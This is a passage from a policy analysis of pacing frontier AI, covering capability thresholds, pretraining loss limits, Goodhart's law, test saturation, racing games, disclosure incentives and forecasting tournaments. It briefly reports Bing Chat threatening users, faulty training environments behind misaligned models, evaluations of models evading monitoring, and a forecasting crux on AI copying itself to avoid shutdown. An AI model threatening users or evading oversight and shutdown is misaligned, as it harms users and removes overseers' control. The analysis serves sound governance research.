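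One approach is to make the difficult risk estimate once, in advance, and use it to set thresholds. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add at most 0.01 percentage points to the yearly probability of a certain biological attack. Modellers estimate that 1,000 people a year would try, and that a model able to give complete instructions would raise each one's chance of success by one in a million. That adds about 0.1 percentage points, ten times the limit, so safeguards have to stop nine attempts in ten. The ability to give complete instructions becomes the capability threshold, and a model that reaches it must have safeguards that stop nine attempts in ten. Testers can check a new model's capability and safeguards without estimating the probability of an attack again.

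Koessler and colleagues want companies to decide mainly by capability thresholds of this kind. They would use the risk limit to inform those thresholds but not determine them, because risk estimates may be wrong and companies would have a reason to produce low ones. They also think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, since that depends on how one weighs harms against benefits and the cost of safeguards.

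Most companies and officials have since adopted the capability thresholds without the risk limits. Developers that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act must define risk tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. The nine company policies with capability thresholds in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* follow the same pattern. Leaving out the risk limits is convenient, but it also leaves out the justification for the thresholds. If a company says it will add safeguards once a model gives "significant" help to an amateur weapon-builder, but never says how much risk it accepts, outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is too high.

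Some people inside the companies want firmer limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called for company frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforce. He did not say in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) what the bars should measure, but he proposed a possible measure eleven weeks later.

### A limit on how well models predict text

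Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, giving a probability to each possible next fragment of a passage. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for good results. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts at the end of the first stage. If p is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next,

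loss = average of −ln(p)

and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the two always rank models in the same order. A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare models on this measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's figures, which companies normally keep secret. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

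A model's loss has a clear advantage over a count of operations as a basis for a limit. If a company finds a way to get the same result with half as many training operations, the count falls by half but the loss stays the same.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), describes a proposal for "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. These measurements would determine automatically when a company has to stop, but people would have to judge when its understanding and monitoring are good enough for it to continue.

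People also have to choose the limit, and the figures are of little help. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The post also points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

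*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis of OpenAI's data, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one. Regulators who agreed on a limit of 0.70, thinking it was years away, might have to enforce it before they had hired anyone to check it.

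Two broader indices of capability show no such break in the trend. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could explain the mismatch, but Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that this is only a hypothesis. Whether an alarm tied to the pace of progress would have gone off in 2026 depends on which measure it used.

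### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it ignores everything the model learns in reinforcement learning. The evidence is a set of models with similar losses and very different scores on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, lists these:

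| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. This limit would have ranked the two models in the wrong order, though a limit that only misses some capable models may still be useful.

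Kaplan also objects that companies could manipulate the number. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), he argues that a company could adjust its training so that the measured loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable, avoiding the limit at almost no cost. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z and so gives a probability of zero to every fragment that contains one. Its average loss is infinite, because −ln(0) is infinite, yet it could be brilliant at everything that doesn't need the letter. An inspector would notice the missing Z but might overlook a subtler manipulation.

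A common limit would also need a common test. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights, because each company measured loss on its own text. Models also divide text into fragments in different ways, which changes the average loss per fragment. Independent testers could solve much of this by giving every model the same secret text and averaging over characters instead of fragments, but companies would have to let them test unreleased models.

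His other objection is that if a limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic trains models this way in thousands of practice environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds, citing Anthropic's post, that companies could also use the pause to find better ways to train, and might then cross the next limit faster than they would have without it.

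Anthropic competes with OpenAI and has its own reasons to prefer one limit to another, but others can check the central claim. Vladimir Ivanov did so with 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, from its pretraining loss and release date. The release date captures whatever improved over time apart from pretraining. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52% as fast as the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%).

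If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov points out that this may still be worth doing, and might even be the right amount of slowing. He is unsure whether the result does carry over. Nobody was subject to a cap during those 18 months, and a cap would give companies more reason to improve later training.

Alongside loss, Kaplan would track how capable the finished model is, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but much harder to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track how much of the company's research AI performs and how well people oversee AI agents, and promises access for outside evaluators. METR has already tried to assess from the inside how much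 AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible readings. A government could write a loss of 0.70 into a treaty as a threshold, but it would need a panel of experts to decide when AI had doubled the speed of research.

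### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in the economy tend to break down once a central bank tries to use them for control. The general version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure used as a target tends to stop measuring what it was chosen for.

This can happen without any cheating. Suppose a company has 10 units of effort, and each unit adds 2 points of capability if spent on pretraining or 1.5 if spent on later training. The company spends everything on pretraining and gets 20 points. A regulator looks at many such companies and finds that capability is always twice the effort spent on pretraining. It caps that effort at 4 units, expecting capability to fall to 8 points. The company moves its other 6 units to later training and gets 8 + 9 = 17 points. The pattern the regulator found held only while companies were free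 to spend all their effort on pretraining.

Kaplan's prediction about reinforcement learning follows this logic, as does the doubt about Ivanov's 52%, a number that describes how companies behaved when loss was not a target. Deliberately worsening the loss figure is different, because the company changes the measurement without changing the model. An auditor with access to the training process might catch that. A shift of effort is easier to catch, since the company doesn't need to hide it, but the shift breaks no rule.

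Measures can fail for reasons other than Goodhart's law. Nobody has shown that Anthropic kept its models below 10²⁶ operations to avoid a legal threshold, and training with less compute saves money whatever the law is. That threshold became a worse indicator of danger because the technology improved. Regulators can correct for such changes by updating the figure, but if companies are trying to get around the measure, they will respond to the new figure too.

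One defence is to make the rule so broad that companies can't avoid it by shifting effort to work it doesn't cover. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried to write a limit on the computation companies spend on making AI more capable that would hold even if companies relabelled their work. Counting everything an AI company does would achieve that, but it would also restrict safety research. They therefore exempt some activities and, in doubtful cases, would rather count harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. Each exemption spares some harmless work from the limit, but companies can then argue that other work qualifies for it too.

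### When the tests run out

Capability thresholds depend on tests, which become less useful as models approach the highest achievable score. Researchers call a test saturated when this happens. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes the saturation of MMLU, a test made up of exam questions. GPT-3 answered 43.9% correctly in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much higher, and the remaining differences between models may be noise.

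Companies use tests of the easy parts of a dangerous task to show that a model is below a threshold. A low score is good evidence of this, because a model that fails at the easy parts almost certainly can't do the whole task. Once models saturate the test, their scores can no longer rule out that they have crossed the threshold. High scores don't show that they have crossed it either, because the real task may be much harder than the test.

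METR designed its best-known measure, the length of software task an AI can complete, to last longer. Its tasks take human programmers from a few seconds to about 30 hours. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. Adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. If a company had promised to stop at 40 hours, it could not have known from this result whether to stop.

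Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, timing one programmer on one 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few good programmers can spare a month. Lee adds that long projects in real workplaces involve colleagues and changing goals, and that people often disagree about whether the work was done well. METR had the same trouble by November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

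Companies therefore had to decide by other means whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The report based this conclusion partly on a survey of the company's staff about their use of the model.

METR reviewed that part of the report and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and its framing may have affected the replies. Earlier METR research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also objected to the argument around the survey, because AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before it automated all of it.

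Some of these faults are easy to correct. If 15 employees answer and none of them thinks a model could replace a researcher, up to about 18% of all employees could still think so. If 150 answered and none thought so, that limit would fall to 2%. But a larger survey would still measure opinions, and if heavy users tend to overestimate or underestimate what the model does for them, surveying more of them wouldn't correct the error.

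METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a major field. The absence of reports is useful evidence only after release, when a dangerous model would already have been in use. Still, the case shows that outside reviewers can separate a sound conclusion from a weak argument for it. It also shows that the decision had come to depend largely on judgement rather than a number. Anthropic's staff gave opinions, the company built an argument on them, and METR judged the argument.

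### Rules and the people who can rewrite them

The argument for a rigid rule, even though all this seems to favour deciding each case on its merits, is that people can set the rule before they are under pressure to release a model. By the time a model is ready, the company has paid for it and customers are waiting, while the danger is still uncertain. Managers in that position can nearly always find a reason to make an exception. If they set the limit a year earlier, they don't know which product it will stop. Koessler and colleagues count this as an advantage of risk thresholds, because a fixed limit prevents motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable.

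The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made the same argument about governments in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). They showed that a government that picks the best policy afresh at every moment can end up with worse results than one bound by a rule. For example, a government might promise never to compensate people who build on a flood plain, then find it cruel to refuse them after a flood. People who expect compensation will build there anyway.

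When a risk limit is fixed in advance, however, managers who can't dispute the limit may be tempted to dispute the risk estimate instead. This is why Koessler and colleagues worry about artificially low estimates. Anthropic's miscounting of a survey answer was probably an honest mistake, but the error was convenient for the company, and it took an outsider to report it.

Companies can also change the limit. OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if it rated the model's risk after safeguards "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version lets leaders release a highly capable model if they judge that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It also dropped persuasion from the risk categories the company tracks and introduced the exception for competitors' releases. Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed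 the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a weaker one, partly because rivals would carry on even if it paused.

Neither company's limit determined the outcome by itself. Leaders at both companies still had the power and the right to decide otherwise, by amending the policy instead of making an exception to it. A sceptic can fairly say that such a promise restrains a company only as long as the company tolerates it.

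Because OpenAI's old rules were public, journalists could compare them with the new ones and report what the company had removed. If OpenAI had instead judged each release case by case from the start, nobody could have shown that it had become more permissive. Written limits make it harder for a company to change its mind, though evidently not hard enough to prevent it.

Some changes to thresholds are improvements. If a company were still bound by the tests it chose in 2023, every new model would pass its threshold. Laws are harder to rewrite, which makes them harder for companies to weaken but also makes their mistakes harder to correct. California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations will stay in force until someone with legal authority changes it, even if many capable models fall below it.

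It may help to make limits harder to loosen than to tighten. A company could tighten its limits at once, but would have to wait several months and get an outside body's consent before loosening them. The delay would separate the decision from the launch of any particular model. The European procedure already works partly this way, since a company that wants an exemption has to persuade the Commission, which has no product to sell.

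## Incentives: what better information cannot change

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because its rivals would carry on anyway. How much such decisions can change with better information depends on what each company gains by racing.

### Two games

Suppose two companies each decide whether to race ahead with more capable AI or slow down while safety research catches up. The table shows one company's payoffs in two versions of this choice, and its rival faces the same payoffs.

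| | Prisoner's dilemma: rival slows | Prisoner's dilemma: rival races | Assurance game: rival slows | Assurance game: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing earns a company one point more whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. If a perfect forecaster told each company what the other was about to do, neither would change its plans.

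In the assurance game, each company does best by matching its rival. If a company thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, it can expect 4p points from slowing down and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so it should slow down when p is above two thirds. Two companies that each put p at one half will race and get 2 points each. If each can see that the other is slowing down, and knows that the other can see it slowing down too, both can get 4. A tool that gave them this shared knowledge would therefore gain each company two points in the assurance game, but nothing in the prisoner's dilemma.

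Information about the danger can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose the companies had overlooked a probability d that, if either one races, a disaster leaves both with nothing. Racing against a slow rival is then worth 4(1 − d), which is less than the 3 from slowing down too if d is above 25%, while racing against a racing rival still beats slowing down. A risk model that raised both companies' estimate of d from 10% to 30% could therefore make a joint slowdown possible. The same evidence would have less effect if the disaster mostly hurt other people, because a company's payoffs don't include those losses unless somebody makes it pay for them.

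In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar pattern in an ongoing race between two firms. In their model, disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, which advances at a fixed speed. Both firms race if the risk is low and hold back to the pace of safety research if it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

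Some executives talk as if they were in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. These answers are weak evidence, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to say the same, since it gains three points if it persuades its rival to slow down while it keeps racing.

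Researchers also disagree about which game describes the race between states. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that a race to artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing makes accidents more likely and pushes opponents to race too, so a state may serve its own interests better by holding back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) presents a model in which much depends on the winner's advantage, which ranges from 0 (coming first brings nothing extra) to 1 (the winner takes everything). Nobody can measure this advantage in advance, so two governments with the same intelligence reports could still disagree about it, and therefore about whether a pause is in their interest.

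### When knowing more about rivals raises the danger

A tool that reveals how advanced each company is can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) reached this conclusion in *Racing to the Precipice* with a model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

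A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The letter e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| What the teams know | e = 1, µ = 2 | e = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
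| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing about capabilities take full precautions in both examples, because a small cut in safety improves their chance of winning too little to justify the extra risk. When everyone's capability is public, the leader can work out how much safety it can maintain without being overtaken. If the leader has safety level s and a lead of Δ, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for an expected payoff of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up, where e is the level of enmity. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. Two teams that discover they are almost level take hardly any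 precautions.

In the right-hand column, teams are safer when everything is public than when each knows only its own capability. The claim in the paper's abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities is therefore too strong, even for this model. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this exception, which arises when enmity is low and precautions slow a team down a lot.

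They also assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If kᵢ and kⱼ are the performance levels of two states after they have paid for their precautions, then

P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10. Public information has two opposite effects in this model. States that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is the larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public information is usually safer than private information.

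The American atomic bomb project put speed before safety partly because its leaders didn't know how far Germany had got. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail to build one. Accurate intelligence might have slowed that race. Companies that launch similar AI models a few weeks apart, and all keep their customers, are in a race where coming first brings little advantage, which favours publishing comparable figures such as pretraining loss. Coming first would matter far more if the first company to automate AI research could gain a permanent lead.

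*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people also reacted to their position, choosing unsafe development more often when they were behind. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. Players in a game risk much less than a company does, so the effect may differ in size for companies. But a public ranking of AI companies could still have this effect, because every company except the leader would see that it was behind.

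### What companies choose to report

A regulator who wants to use a risk model usually has to get the inputs from the company it regulates. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses how much an informed sender can convey to a receiver who wants something different. Suppose a company knows how dangerous its AI model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the regulator considers every value equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of its rules to match the danger, and the company wants them 10 points laxer. No exact report would be credible, because a company whose model is at 80 would report 70 if the regulator took reports at face value, and 60 once the regulator had learned to add 10.

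The company can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 70. The regulator then sets the strictness at 85 or 35, the middle of each range. A company at exactly 70 wants a strictness of 60, which is equally far from 85 and 35, so companies above 70 prefer to report "high" and companies below it prefer to report "low". If the two sides' preferred strictness differed by only 2 points, the company could convey which of up to five ranges the danger was in. If it differed by 25 or more, the company could convey nothing. Better tests inside the company would not help the regulator, who would still learn only whether the danger was above or below 70.

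The regulator can learn much more if it can check what it is told. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts unverifiable messages with verifiable disclosure, where the sender can withhold evidence but can't lie. Silence then becomes informative. If the regulator knows that every company has run a certain test, and treats silence as the worst possible score, the company with the best score will publish it, then the company with the second best, and so on. This stops working when the regulator can't tell which companies ran the test, because a silent company may have nothing to report.

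Outsiders often can't tell why an AI system failed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published an account of the technical and institutional choices that led to them. Such an account would have helped other developers, but it would also have embarrassed Microsoft.

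Companies that face regulation also produce or pay for much of the research that regulators rely on. Casper and colleagues point to a 2024 article that called for AI policy to meet a high standard of evidence. Five of its seventeen authors had company ties that the article did not disclose, and one of them was Meta's vice president of AI research. Casper and colleagues compare such calls to the tobacco industry's long insistence that the science was unsettled. The comparison is a little unfair to people who want evidence before accepting a costly rule. Undisclosed ties don't make an argument wrong, but they give readers a reason to look harder for what it leaves out.

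A company may also keep quiet about a danger because a warning could reveal its progress to rivals. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, which warned defenders but also advertised the model. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this problem with two laboratories. In its analysis, dangerous abilities are more common in advanced systems, so even a warning without performance figures suggests that the sender is ahead, and the rival may speed up. The most advanced laboratories lose the most from this, so they withhold warnings more often.

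Paying laboratories to report is only a partial remedy. Over a certain range, doubling the total benefit a laboratory gets from a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival speed up, so the rival speeds up four times as often. An official who counted the warnings and checked their accuracy would see only an improvement. Ding finds that adding a confidential channel alongside public warnings can make each public warning much less likely to provoke the rival. But if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, its warnings lower the overall risk even after the rival's response.

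### Prediction markets inside companies

Conflicts between companies can't explain why managers ignore good forecasts about their own projects. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 54 cents implies a probability of about 54%. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets that Google, Ford and Koch Industries ran for their employees. At Ford, the market's forecasts of weekly car sales had a mean squared error 25% lower than the company expert's, though the evidence for a difference is inconclusive (p = 0.104). Google's traders were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time, but this bias had largely disappeared by the end of the period studied.

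Google's managers sometimes acted on the prices. For six quarters the company had failed to hire a senior executive for a new project, and traders bet heavily that it would fail again. An executive joked at a staff meeting that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing at this company". Management then changed its plans and made the hire that quarter.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or limited a prediction market after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects became a well-known debacle. They suggest several possible reasons. Executives may not want anyone to measure a project's quality before customers have seen it. They may have already known about the trouble and wanted to protect morale. A forecast of failure could also count as inside information, which would oblige the company to restrict employees' share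 trading or tell investors early.

In *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Dan Schwarz, who launched the company's second internal prediction market in 2020, describes more ordinary obstacles. He offered the market to the managers who forecast how many computers and how much power the data centres would need. Most accepted that it would make their forecasts more accurate, but they had little to gain from accuracy because Google rewarded them for forecasts that were transparent, easy to adjust and compatible with other systems. At the self-driving car company Waymo, a vice president told Schwarz that forecasts of safety metrics would help divisions share information, but that the vice president's own division was trying to restrict it.

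Schwarz also blames himself for focusing his 2022 forecasting contest on Google's own language models, when executives would have found forecasts about OpenAI and Microsoft more useful. He now thinks a company can act much more easily on forecasts about competitors, because they don't threaten anyone at the company.

Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland reviewed the record of corporate prediction markets in 2021 for the lending company Upstart and advised it against starting one. They were much more confident that companies abandon these markets than about why. Their possible explanations include clumsy software, the staff time that trading takes, and the difficulty of writing questions that bear on a real decision. Decisions might also improve by 20% without anyone noticing. The economist Robin Hanson, who built one of the first corporate markets in 1990, has a more political explanation. He argues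 that markets expose hypocrisy and take away people's excuses.

AI forecasters may help test these explanations, because they need no traders and cost very little. If expense was the main obstacle, companies should now start using internal forecasts widely. If they buy forecasts about their competitors but avoid them for their own flagship projects, Hanson's explanation will look more plausible.

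### When outsiders can verify conduct

Tools can change incentives if they let somebody detect what a company is doing and penalise it. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing gains a company one point whatever its rival does. If an inspector detects racing with probability q and imposes a fine F, racing stops paying when

q × F > 1

The fine has to exceed two points if the chance of detection is 50%, and ten points if the chance is 10%. A company can't pay more than it has, so a very large fine may be impossible to collect. Good detection therefore matters most when the prize for winning is large.

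False alarms weaken the deterrent. If a company that slowed down still has a probability r of being fined, the condition becomes (q − r) × F > 1. When q is 50% and r is 20%, the fine has to exceed about 3.3 points instead of two. So once a penalty depends on the tool's findings, a more accurate tool is valuable even in the prisoner's dilemma. Penalties also help in the assurance game, where an expected fine of one point lowers the trust a company needs in its rival from two thirds to one third.

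Detection also has to be quick. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can see each other's AI only after a delay, when a model moves from internal use to release. If safety research advances at half the speed of a racing firm and the delay is six months, a firm that secretly races can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival finds out. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay is short enough. Such delays already exist. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by Mowshowitz, a report that Anthropic published in August covered events only up to 15 July. The report included an unreleased model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

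Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators who work inside the companies, as METR's have done, could shorten the delay in detection and make restraint possible in more cases. This would not work where the risk to the firms' own profits is low, because both firms would then race however closely they watched each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, the first improvements in detection speed can do harm when firms trust each other only moderately. Each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop, so each may wait instead of stopping at once. Further improvements in speed remove this problem.

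There are several proposals for this kind of verification. Casper and colleagues proposed 15 goals for policies that would produce evidence about AI risks, and found that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US could all do much more to meet them. In 2026, an open letter with more than 1,300 signatures asked Washington to back work across countries on tools for pacing frontier AI. Anthropic's promised access for outside evaluators and Pachocki's mandatory safety bars would serve the same purpose.

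METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) gives some idea of what an invited evaluator can do. Anthropic supplied a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, and METR tried to mark where its conclusions depended on evidence the public could not see. Readers have to trust METR about that evidence, which is still easier than trusting a company with a product to sell. But Anthropic could decide what to share, and a company that is free to turn evaluators away can exclude the one most likely to find a problem.

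A binding system would need a law that obliges companies to admit evaluators, and someone to appoint and pay those evaluators. Legislators would also have to define racing, set the penalty and decide what evaluators may publish. Critics warn that such rules could mainly protect the companies that are ahead. Better measurement can narrow these disputes, but much of the remaining disagreement is about who should bear which burdens. When Meyer began his work on automated risk models, he believed that coordination fails mainly because experts talk past one another. He concluded that even perfect communication would not end disagreements about values, priorities and acceptable risk, and that tools can clarify these disagreements but not resolve them.

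The problem is harder between states, because no authority above them can collect the fine. Each would have to rely on the other's fear of a renewed race. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sustain restraint this way, each holding back as long as the other does and racing permanently after any breach. The threat is credible only if each side can detect a breach in time, and it deters only if both would rather hold back together than race together.

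## Psychological obstacles to using what a tool says

Inspections and fines can reduce what a company gains by ignoring a forecast, but they can't make anyone believe it. Even an official with no financial stake may follow every step of a sound analysis and not change her mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people who disagreed about the risk from AI and recorded how much argument changed their views.

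### Four months of persuasion

The people who underestimated AI's test scores in the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also estimated the chance of disaster by 2100. Persuasion was part of the design. From June to October, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, explained them and revised them in teams.

Nobody can wait until 2100 to pay a forecaster for being right, and nobody would collect the prize for correctly predicting extinction. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for distant events. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored better the closer those predictions came. There were also prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The institute's summary of the AI forecasts gives these medians for 2100:

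| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 0.38% | 3% |

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023).

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for most replies, and another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Half the experts dropped out. Scott Alexander's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried about AI more than most. He thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and he didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. The tournament may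 therefore have shown only that slow comment threads don't change people's minds.

### Eight weeks on one question

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a better format, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, met eleven experts who were concerned about AI. Their main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They read, wrote to each other and talked on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

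The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Even this small convergence was partly due to outside events. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought that AI would very probably outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). They gave similar probabilities, 30% and 40%, to a set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction and a collapse in well-being. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by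 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

Participants then looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average. A tool that forecast this event perfectly would therefore leave about 95% of the gap.

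Scientists who run joint experiments with their critics are a little more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of these scientists, about 34% of answers described a change of belief, 24% described no change, and 41% described the matter as complicated. Few scientists abandoned their original theory, but many gained a better understanding of when it holds.

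### Bias or different starting points

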